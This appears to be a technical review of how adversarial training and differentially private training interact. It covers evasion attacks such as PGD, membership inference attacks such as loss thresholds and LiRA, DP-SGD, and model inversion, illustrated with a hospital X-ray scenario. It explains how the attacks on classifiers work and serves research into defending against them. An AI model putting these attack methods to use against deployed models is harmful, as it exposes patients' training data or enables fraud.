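# Adversarial training combined with differentially private training against evasion and membership inference

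## What are the two attacks and the two defences?

Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input at test time, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Differentially private training limits what a trained model can reveal about any single training record. This protects against membership inference attacks, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set. Combining the two methods is meant to give one model both protections.

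*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the private training algorithm that most later work uses, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did the same for adversarial training. The two lines of research had little to do with each other at first. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) complained that researchers typically studied either security or privacy, so it was unclear how defending against one attack affected a model's vulnerability to the other.

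Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on 10,000 greyscale chest X-rays of its own patients, each 224 × 224 pixels and labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy". Other clinics can submit an image and get back a probability for each label. A fraudster could tamper with a healthy scan so that the network labels it "pneumonia", then use the diagnosis for an insurance claim. This is an evasion attack. An employer with a job applicant's X-ray could use the same service to find out whether the hospital trained on it, which is membership inference.

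### Evasion and adversarial training

Let x be an image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is small when the network gives the true label a high probability. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training images. An evasion attacker changes an image to increase the loss while the weights stay fixed. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

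With no limit on the alteration the problem would be trivial, since the fraudster could just send in a sick patient's scan. So researchers give the attacker a perturbation budget γ, the largest alteration allowed, measured in a stated norm. The permitted images form a ball around the original:

$$\mathcal{B}_\gamma(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \gamma\}$$

In the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, the size of an alteration is the largest change to any single pixel. In the ℓ2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, so a big change to a few pixels can count the same as a faint change to all of them. A value of γ means little without the norm and the pixel scale. If grey levels run from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets the fraudster change each of the 50,176 pixels by up to 8 levels, which a radiologist would probably not notice. Many papers rescale the pixels to run from 0 to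 1, which turns that budget into 0.031, and an alteration that uses all of it then has an ℓ2 length of about 7. A budget can also be too large to be worth testing. Mądry and colleagues remark that anyone who may shift every pixel by more than half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The standard way of finding adversarial examples within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from $x^{(0)}$, which is the original image or a random point in the ball around it, the attacker repeats

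$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\gamma(x)}\left[x^{(j)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(j)}, y)\right)\right]$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the nearest permitted image, which in the ℓ∞ case means limiting each pixel's total change to γ. For example, with γ = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at grey level 120 and whose gradient stays positive reaches 128 after four steps and stays there, while other pixels may still change direction as the image around them changes. The method is called projected gradient descent, even though the attacker climbs the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. An older version, the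 fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size γ.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\gamma(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst permitted version of each image, and the hospital solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the average loss on those versions low. In practice, the hospital takes a batch of X-rays, runs a few PGD steps on each one against the current weights, and then makes an ordinary weight update using the altered images and their true labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions, because the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the outer loss. Real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only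 approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. Some variants mix the loss on the original images with the loss on the altered ones, so that the model loses less performance on unaltered images.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test images under a stated attack and budget. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. These 2017 figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that measured robust accuracy can fall when only the attack improves. It is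 therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

To test how close PGD comes to that attacker, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't prove that no worse alteration exists. A proof for a given input and budget, called certified robustness, needs other methods, such as randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The attack used in training also matters, because at large budgets, networks trained on one-step adversarial examples overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. Network size matters as well, since some small networks that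 could learn the task by ordinary training predicted one fixed class for every image after PGD training.

### Membership inference

The employer needs only to send the applicant's X-ray to the hospital's service and look at how confident the answer is. If he correctly guesses that the image was in the training set, he learns that the applicant was once a patient there, as Song and colleagues point out. He would learn much more if the hospital had built the dataset from a single specialist ward. Medicine is also technically awkward because small hospital cohorts often lead to models that memorise a good deal of their training data, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

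Researchers describe the attack as a game. In the version that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use, it runs as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, he picks a record from the training set (a member). On tails, he picks a fresh record from the same population that is not in the set (a non-member).
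3. The attacker receives the record with its true label. She may query the model, and she may draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

With the other records from step 3, she can train shadow models, which imitate the target model. She chooses their training sets, so she can study how their outputs differ between members and non-members and apply what she learns to the target. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced this technique in the first attack of this kind on machine-learning models. The attack worked on models trained with Google's and Amazon's cloud services.

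The simplest measure of an attack is its accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct. Blind guessing has an accuracy of 50%, because the attacker is equally likely to be given a member or a non-member. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that she calls members. Membership advantage, introduced in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When members and non-members are equally likely, this equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.2, and blind guessing has an advantage of 0.

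The simplest attack needs one query and a threshold τ. The attacker guesses "member" if L(θ, x, y) < τ, and "non-member" otherwise. Since the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives the true label, a threshold on the loss is equivalent to a threshold on that probability. If the hospital's network gives the applicant's true label a probability of 0.999, the loss is 0.001; at a probability of 0.80, it is 0.22. The attack works because training lowers the loss on the training records, and it works better the more the model overfits, meaning the more its performance on training records exceeds its performance on new ones. The final loss is still the strongest single predictor of membership, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), and attackers who can see only the model's outputs do nearly as well as those who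 can read its weights.

Carlini and colleagues argue, however, that accuracy and advantage are the wrong way to measure a privacy breach because they are averages. An attack that identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. The second attack is useless in practice, but the first can do serious harm to the people it identifies.

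Carlini and colleagues tested the loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 images, with another 25,000 kept as non-members. The attack was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it should have been surest were members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were non-members. The attack could therefore identify some non-members reliably, but not members. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the attack scored 0%.

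The hospital example shows why a low false positive rate matters. If the employer checks a list of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom were in the training set, an attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% (accuracy 60%) flags 6,000 members and 36,000 non-members, so one flag in seven is correct. An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has an accuracy of only about 52%, but it flags 500 members and 90 non-members, so about 85% of its flags are correct.

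A low loss by itself is weak evidence that a model trained on a record, because some images are easy and get a low loss either way. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues corrects for this by estimating what scores are normal for the particular record. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without it. She fits one bell curve to the record's scores from the models trained with it and another to its scores from the models trained without it, then checks which curve better explains the target model's score. LiRA was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. An "offline" version takes less computation and uses only the shadow models trained without the record. In 2026, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* still described LiRA as widely regarded as the best attack of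 its kind at very low false positive rates.

### Differential privacy

When one membership inference attack performs poorly, a better one may still succeed, and the progression from the loss threshold to LiRA suggests that a better one usually exists. Differential privacy constrains the training procedure, and its guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses.

Call two datasets neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

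$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

An outcome here is a complete trained network. Let S be the set of networks that give the applicant's X-ray a confidence above 99%, and suppose that training without her image produces a network in S 10% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, training with her image can produce one at most 27% of the time. With ε = 8, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2,981, and the probability can rise from 10% to more than 99.9%. A small ε also limits the success of every membership inference attack, but this limit rises quickly as ε grows. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML* that analysts tend to choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, while values up to 10 are usual in deep learning.

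The term δ allows a small chance that the bound on the ratio fails. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a worst case in which a procedure reveals each record in full with probability δ, so an attacker can expect to identify δN people in a dataset of N. For this reason, δ should be well below 1/N. With the hospital's 10,000 images and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of people identified in this worst case is 0.1.

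The definition applies to the training procedure and the whole range of networks it might produce, so nobody can confirm that it holds by inspecting one finished network. It also depends on what counts as a neighbour. This report uses the more common convention, in which neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record. Some papers instead let neighbours differ by the replacement of a record. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee with the same ε is roughly twice as strong, and ε values from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

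The notation can also confuse readers, because papers on evasion usually write ε for the perturbation budget, while papers on privacy write ε for the privacy budget. Mądry and colleagues train with ε = 8, meaning eight levels of pixel brightness, while Ponomareva and colleagues quote a result at ε = 8, meaning the exponent in the inequality above. Mądry and colleagues also use δ for the alteration itself, which is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy. Writing γ for the perturbation budget keeps ε free for privacy.

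Differential privacy owes much of its usefulness to a few properties that let people build large private procedures out of small ones.

**Composition.** If the hospital runs several private procedures on the same records, the combination is still private, but with a weaker guarantee. In the simplest analysis, the ε's and the δ's each add up; more careful analyses give a smaller total. Composition also holds when each procedure depends on the published output of earlier ones. Training relies on this because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

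By the **post-processing** property of differential privacy, computing on a private output loses no further privacy as long as the computation doesn't use the original data again. The hospital can compress the network or put it behind a web service, and an attacker can query it a million times, without changing ε. A computation that does use the original X-rays again needs its own privacy accounting.

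**Group privacy.** The definition protects one record, and a patient may have contributed several. For neighbours that differ in k records, apply the inequality k times, changing one record each time. Each application multiplies the probability by $e^\varepsilon$ and adds another δ, and the later factors multiply the earlier δ's too. The result, as *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states it, is a guarantee with parameters

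$$\left(k\varepsilon, \; \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right)$$

The factor in front of δ is the sum $1 + e^\varepsilon + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$. It has k terms and the last is the largest, so the new δ is at most $k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$. Suppose the hospital has trained with ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and one patient has three X-rays in the set. For that patient, ε is 3.78 and δ is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is already above 1/N. The guarantee is much weaker for larger groups. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with 20 records per person that starts with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ and ends with ε = 40, which provides almost no protection.

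### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent: take a random batch of records, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, move the weights a little way against it, and repeat thousands of times. DP-SGD, the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, changes the step so that no record can have much influence on it and noise hides what influence remains. For a dataset of N records and an intended batch size b, one step goes like this:

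1. **Sample.** Put each record into the batch independently with probability q = b/N. With b = 100, each of the hospital's X-rays has a 1% chance.
2. **Compute per-record gradients.** For each record i in the batch, compute its own gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i)$. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. **Clip.** Replace $g_i$ by $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|_2 / C)$. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
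4. **Sum and add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by b:

$$\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

5. **Update.** Set $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\tilde g_t$, where η is the learning rate.
6. **Account.** Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Clipping makes the proof possible. A neural network's gradient has no built-in upper limit, so without clipping a single strange X-ray could change the weights by any amount. After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length at most C, and the noise can be scaled to match. Doubling C doubles both the largest possible influence of a record and the noise, so C does not affect the privacy calculation, as *Lap2* (2026) also stresses. The ε depends on the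 noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q, the number of steps and the chosen δ. C still strongly affects accuracy, because too small a value distorts the gradients and too large a value adds too much noise to them.

At σ = 4 and b = 100, each coordinate of the averaged gradient gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04C. In a network with a million weights, the whole noise vector is then about 40C long, but the average of 100 clipped gradients is at most C long. Training still works because the noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in a similar direction.

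Random sampling improves privacy. A record that has only a 1% chance of being in the batch is harder to detect, and the privacy loss from each step shrinks roughly in proportion to the sampling probability q when ε is small. The ε that can be proved for the whole run also depends a good deal on the method used to add up the losses. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, which for the hospital would be about 100 passes through its X-rays, the best general composition theorem available to Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss more closely, gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. Later accountants have tightened the figure a bit more.

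The resulting guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the algorithm, has the final weights and controls every other record in the dataset. The usual proof holds even if she also sees the noisy gradient of every step. One drawback is slower training, because neural network software is built to compute batch gradients all at once and step 2 loses much of that efficiency. Some common components also need replacing or separate treatment, such as batch normalisation, which mixes information between the records of a batch.

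The accounting used to calculate ε assumes the independent random sampling of step 1, but many programmers shuffle the dataset and go through it in order, which is faster. Shuffling also gives some privacy benefit, but the best guarantees known when Ponomareva and colleagues wrote were weaker than those for random sampling. They call it common, "though inaccurate", to train on shuffled data and report the ε for random sampling. An ε from a paper that does not describe its batches may therefore be too low.

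## Does adversarial training alone expose the training data?

Adversarial training alone usually exposes the training data. On the standard image benchmarks, membership inference attacks tend to work better against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones, sometimes much better. The exceptions suggest that the extra leakage comes from how robust models overfit rather than from robustness itself.

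### Six defences under attack

Song and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on models trained with six defences against evasion. Three of the defences train on adversarial examples that a gradient attack finds:

- PGD training is the method of Mądry and colleagues.
- Distributional adversarial training replaces the hard limit on the alteration with a penalty that grows with its size.
- Difference-based adversarial training, better known as TRADES, uses the ordinary loss on the original image and adds a penalty when the model's predictions on the original and altered images differ.

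The other three are verifiable defences. They compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball around a training image and train the model to lower that bound, so that some of its predictions can be certified. They are named after their methods of computing the bound: duality, abstract interpretation and interval bound propagation.

The datasets were Yale Face (2,414 greyscale photographs of 38 people under varying light), Fashion-MNIST (70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget γ was 8 levels out of 255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10, and about 25 for Fashion-MNIST.

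Song and colleagues started with the usual threshold on the model's confidence in the true label. They then added an attack designed for robust models, which alters the image with PGD before applying the threshold. In the hospital example, the employer would alter the applicant's X-ray and guess "member" if the network's confidence in the true label stayed high. PGD needs the model's gradients, so he would need the weights or enough queries to estimate the gradients. He would not need to know the exact budget used in training. On Yale Face, the attack worked best with a budget of 9 or 10 levels against models trained with 8.

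The table gives the accuracy of both attacks in per cent, with unaltered inputs before the slash and adversarial inputs after it. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Song and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy in each case, so the figures are for an attacker who sets it perfectly.

| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85 / 54.27 | 57.12 / 50.95 | 57.43 / 50.86 |
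| PGD | 61.69 / 68.83 | 58.32 / 64.49 | 74.89 / 75.67 |
| Distributional | 62.23 / 64.07 | 57.35 / 59.49 | 67.16 / 64.24 |
| Difference-based (TRADES) | 58.06 / 65.59 | 57.02 / 58.83 | 61.18 / 67.08 |
| Duality | 55.90 / 60.40 | 50.58 / 50.42 | not tested |
| Abstract interpretation | 65.11 / 65.64 | 50.79 / 50.69 | not tested |
| Interval bound propagation | 60.45 / 66.28 | 52.13 / 52.06 | not tested |

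On CIFAR-10, the better attack for each model was 57.43% accurate against the ordinary model and 75.67% accurate against the PGD-trained one, raising the membership advantage from 0.15 to 0.51. The first figure comes from the attack that uses unaltered inputs, and the second from the new attack. With unaltered inputs, accuracy rose from 57.43% to 74.89%, so the new attack added less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, compared with about seven on Yale Face.

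Song and colleagues also tried an attack on the verifiable defences that thresholds the lowest confidence the verification method could not rule out within the budget. This was the strongest attack on Yale Face, with 76.05% accuracy against interval bound propagation. Its advantage was 0.52, about 4.5 times that of the best attack on the ordinary model. PGD training also raised the advantage on non-image data, roughly doubling it from 0.11 to 0.20 on a model that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensor readings.

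These figures are averages, and some groups fare much worse than others. In one variant, the attacker made nine altered versions of each CIFAR-10 image, one aimed at each wrong label, and trained a small network to recognise training images from the model's outputs. The network was right 91% of the time for cats and 69% for cars.

### Why members stand out

Adversarial training lowers the loss throughout the ball around each training image, but the resulting robustness carries over only partly to other images. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model had 96% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images, a gap of 49 points. Its clean accuracy was nearly 100% on training images and 87% on test images, a gap of 13 points.

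The robust gap explains nearly all of the adversarial-input attack's success on this model. An attacker who ignores confidence and guesses "member" whenever the model labels the altered image correctly is right for 96% of members and 53% of non-members. Her accuracy is 74.7%, one point below that of the attack with a tuned confidence threshold. The same rule is useless against the ordinary model, whose robust accuracy is 0% on both training and test images. This is also why altering the input made the attack on ordinary models worse.

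Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied this problem, which they called robust overfitting. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, summarises their finding that the gap between training and test error is larger for robust error than for ordinary error, though simple measures such as early stopping can reduce it.

But an attacker can do well without altering any images, as the 74.89% on CIFAR-10 shows. On unaltered images, the losses of members and non-members differ more in the robust model than in the ordinary one. Song and colleagues attribute this to the greater influence of single training images on the robust model. They removed ten training images, one from each class, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in total, and the changes were larger for the robust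 model. Differential privacy limits this influence, so adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect to DP-SGD.

Three further experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation. The adversarial-input attack was 66% accurate when Song and colleagues altered half of the training images, 72% when they altered three quarters, and 76% when they altered all of them. Perturbation budgets of 2, 4 and 8 levels gave accuracies of 67%, 72% and 76%. Wider networks also leaked more. Song and colleagues suggest thinking of the ball around a training image as a set of virtual training points. A network needs a lot of capacity to fit them all, and with that capacity it can also memorise a good deal about the image at the centre.

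A network without enough capacity can leak less about its training data, as the three verifiable defences did on Fashion-MNIST. The best attack on any of these models was 52.67% accurate, compared with 57.12% for the ordinary model. This contradicts Song and colleagues' conclusion that all six defences increase the risk. These models probably leaked less because they barely fitted their training data. The one trained with duality classified 75% of its training images and 74% of its test images correctly, so there was little difference for an attacker to find. It was also a poor classifier, since the ordinary model got 92% of the test images right.

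To check this, Song and colleagues used the duality method to train a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the dataset and few enough for the network to fit. The best attack was 71.5% accurate against the ordinary model. Against the robust models, its accuracy rose to 78.5% at a budget of 0.75 levels, then fell to 72.7% at 1.5 levels, where the network again began to have trouble fitting its training images. Training with a larger budget therefore does not always increase leakage, even within one method.

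### When adversarial training reduces the risk

Hayes proves a similar result in a setting simple enough for exact formulas. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1, and each of its coordinates comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation s, so μ is the signal strength and s is the amount of noise. The classifier is linear, its loss is −y⟨θ, x⟩, and no weight may exceed a fixed size. Hayes measures overfitting by the loss gap, the average loss on new records minus the average on training records. Under some simplifying assumptions, a larger gap makes membership inference easier.

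With n training records, the weight on a coordinate depends on the average of yx over the training set. In ordinary training, only the sign of the average matters. In adversarial training, it also matters whether the average is larger in size than γ, since an attacker with that budget can cancel any weaker signal. If the average is likely to fall close to γ, a few records can decide which side it lands on, and the model depends heavily on its particular training set. Hayes's formulas imply that the adversarially trained model has the larger loss gap exactly when

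$$e^{-n(\mu-\gamma)^2/2s^2} + e^{-n(\mu+\gamma)^2/2s^2} > 2\,e^{-n\mu^2/2s^2}$$

With μ = 0.1, s = 1 and γ = 0.05, the inequality holds only for training sets of at least 105 records, so adversarial training increases overfitting on those sets and reduces it on smaller ones. Both gaps shrink towards zero as n grows. At γ = 0.2, the inequality never holds, so adversarial training reduces overfitting at every training set size.

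The second case has little practical value. A budget of 2μ lets the attacker move every coordinate by the full distance between the two class means, which turns a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other. Hayes accepts that a perfect classifier should label such records differently, and that "adversarial examples" is a misnomer for them. A model trained this way may be more private, but it isn't robust in any useful sense.

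The small-set case is more interesting because it can arise at normal budgets. Hayes trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8 levels and attacked them with a loss threshold. Hayes reports that robust models trained on 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ordinary ones. The difference can't have been large, since Hayes also describes the attack's accuracy on the two kinds of model as equivalent for small training sets. Both kinds leaked less with larger training sets, but the ordinary models improved faster, and the robust models were clearly more exposed on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

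Robust models therefore don't always leak more. Song and colleagues left open whether robustness and privacy fundamentally conflict, because leakage rises when robustness fails to generalise, which a better training method might fix. But the exceptions so far involve models with too little capacity, training sets of a few hundred images, or perturbation budgets so large that they change an image's true class. The hospital has 10,000 X-rays and would want a network that fits them well and resists perturbations too small for a radiologist to notice, so it should expect adversarial training to make membership inference easier.

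### Attacks calibrated to each record

These experiments mostly used one threshold for all records and reported average accuracy. Hayes justifies the single threshold by noting that separate thresholds improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point in tests. But a later paper, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), reports that adjusting the threshold to each record makes attacks much stronger.

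Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, used such an attack on robust models. They trained 128 ResNet-50 networks for each adversarial training method and dataset, so that every record was in the training sets of 64 networks and missing from those of the other 64, and attacked them with LiRA. The figures are averages over ten of the networks:

| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
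|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 81.3% | 36.0% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8% | 44.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 50.9% | 15.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.4% | 18.9% | 52.6% |

These are serious leaks. If the attack worked as well on X-rays as it did on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the employer with a list of 100,000 people, 10,000 of them members, would flag about 2,030 members and 90 non-members. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and fewer examples of each, the attack identified two thirds of the members at the same false positive rate of 0.1%.

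The results don't show how much of the leakage adversarial training caused, because Luo and Li give no LiRA figures for ordinary models trained on the same data splits. They support the claim that adversarial training raises the risk by citing Song and colleagues and a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*.

Of the two kinds of adversarial training, TRADES leaked less than PGD training on both datasets and was also more robust. Song and colleagues had found much the same on CIFAR-10 five years earlier. The two methods had almost equal robust accuracy on test images (46.5% and 46.6%), but the best membership inference attack was 67% accurate against TRADES and 76% against PGD training. TRADES had a much lower robust accuracy on the training images, 76% instead of 96%, so the gap between its training and test robust accuracy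 was smaller. A hospital's choice of method can therefore affect how much its model leaks at a given level of robustness.

Indirect evidence from 2026 also supports the link with overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. If this holds for robust models too, the hospital could roughly estimate the added risk by comparing the ratio before and after adversarial training, without running an attack.

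### A related tension in model inversion

Model inversion is a different privacy attack, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data of a class looked like, such as the face of a person a face recognition model can identify. In the recent experiments, the attacker has the model's weights and uses an image generator to search for a face that the model assigns to the target person. The attacker learns what the person looks like, but not whether a particular photograph was in the training set.

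An early study by Mejia and colleagues (2019), *Robust or Private?*, found that adversarial training made models more vulnerable to model inversion, as later work reports. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, approached the question from the other side and tested whether defences against inversion make models easier to fool. They concentrated on three:

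- MID penalises the mutual information between the training images and the network's internal features.
- BiDO penalises another measure of statistical dependence between them.
- TL-DMI trains most of the network on other data and uses the private images only to fine-tune the rest.

None of these provides differential privacy, which requires a proven limit on the influence of a single record, so the results are not evidence about DP-SGD.

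Attackers could reconstruct faces from networks trained on the face dataset FaceScrub. An independent classifier recognised the reconstructions for 88% of the people when the network was an undefended ResNet-152, and for 19% when it was defended by TL-DMI. Under alterations of about an eighth of a grey level, robust accuracy was 90% without the defence and 0% with it. Across 18 models, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three tiny alteration sizes together closely predicted the reconstruction rate (pseudo-R² = 0.95). The alterations had to be tiny because every model, defended or not, had a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual 8 levels.

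Torp and colleagues think the reason is the kind of features a network uses. Robust features, such as the shape of a nose, are meaningful to people and help an attacker reconstruct a face. Non-robust features also predict the right label but look like faint noise. To test this explanation, they took ten networks and applied a reversed form of adversarial training, which rewards non-robust features, to five chosen at random. The reconstruction rate was 84% for the untreated networks and 6.5% for the treated ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the training method was the only planned difference between the two groups.

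If that account is right, faces should be easiest to reconstruct from adversarially trained models. In a follow-up study, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested some of these models and at first found the opposite. With the standard attack on FaceScrub, the reconstruction rate was 82% for the undefended network and 43% for the more strongly adversarially trained one. But when an adversarially trained classifier judged the same images, the rates were 46% and 90%.

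Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as ground truth. The standard judge may miss visible facial structure, while the robust judge may favour images from a network that relies on the same kind of features. A separate measure, the distance between reconstructed and real faces in another face recognition network, is inconclusive because it puts the undefended model between the two adversarially trained ones.

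The follow-up also shows that the measured leak depends heavily on the attack. When Smith and colleagues changed only the attack's loss function and learning rate, the reconstruction rate for one defence, NegLS, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Even with these stronger attacks, the standard judge recognised fewer faces reconstructed from the adversarially trained networks than from the undefended one.

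## Does private training alone make a model easier to fool?

Private training alone can make a model much easier to fool, but it doesn't have to. In experiments from 2020 and 2021, networks trained with DP-SGD were usually less robust than ordinary ones. A later study found some private networks that were more robust than ordinary ones, and others with the same ε that had almost no robustness.

### Early evidence of harm

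In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained two copies of a small network on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one normally and the other with DP-SGD, using σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives an ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Clean accuracy was 99.1% for the ordinary network and 96.5% for the private one.

The private network was 2.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean inputs, and the gap widened to as much as 15.4 points under the one-step attack. It reached almost 20 points under 40 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), with robust accuracy of 80.4% for the ordinary network and 60.9% for the private one. This widening suggests that private training reduced robustness as well as clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, the gap nearly vanished because both networks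 got 1% or less.

Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated each test image's distance from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, by dividing the difference between two class scores by the size of that difference's gradient. Private training reduced the average ℓ2 distance from 1.97 to 1.65, or about 16%. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was about 11%. They relied on distances there because the clean accuracies, 81.3% and 70.1%, were too far apart for a useful comparison under attack. On MNIST, the largest curvature of the loss surface around test images was also about 100 times as high in the private network as in the ordinary one, and such sharp curvature means that a small change to an image can raise the loss a lot.

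These measurements all depend on the network's gradients, which can mislead, but Tursynbek and colleagues ran a test that does not. They tested both networks on images of digits with everyday corruptions such as blur, rotation and fog. Average accuracy was 90.7% for the ordinary network and 74.7% for the private one. Fog reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 91.6% and the private network's to 27.0%. Although a model can resist corruptions and not evasion attacks, or the reverse, the result suggests that the private network really was fragile.

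More noise made the networks less robust. To test the effect of clipping alone, Tursynbek and colleagues lowered the clipping threshold C while keeping the amount of noise fixed, and robustness fell again. This does not really isolate clipping, because shortening the gradients also increases the noise relative to the signal.

### Gradient masking

But when Tursynbek and colleagues raised C to 3 or more, accuracy under the one-step attack levelled off at large budgets, and the level was higher for larger C. They concluded that privacy and robustness do not always conflict, and suggested that gradient noise helps a network find better solutions.

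Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, found that gradient masking can make privately trained models look more robust than they are. A model's gradients are masked when they give an attacker little help in finding nearby adversarial examples. PGD cannot move a pixel whose gradient is zero. If the remaining gradients are huge and change erratically, a step in their direction may not raise the loss either. The attack then fails, but an attacker who doesn't need gradients can still fool the model.

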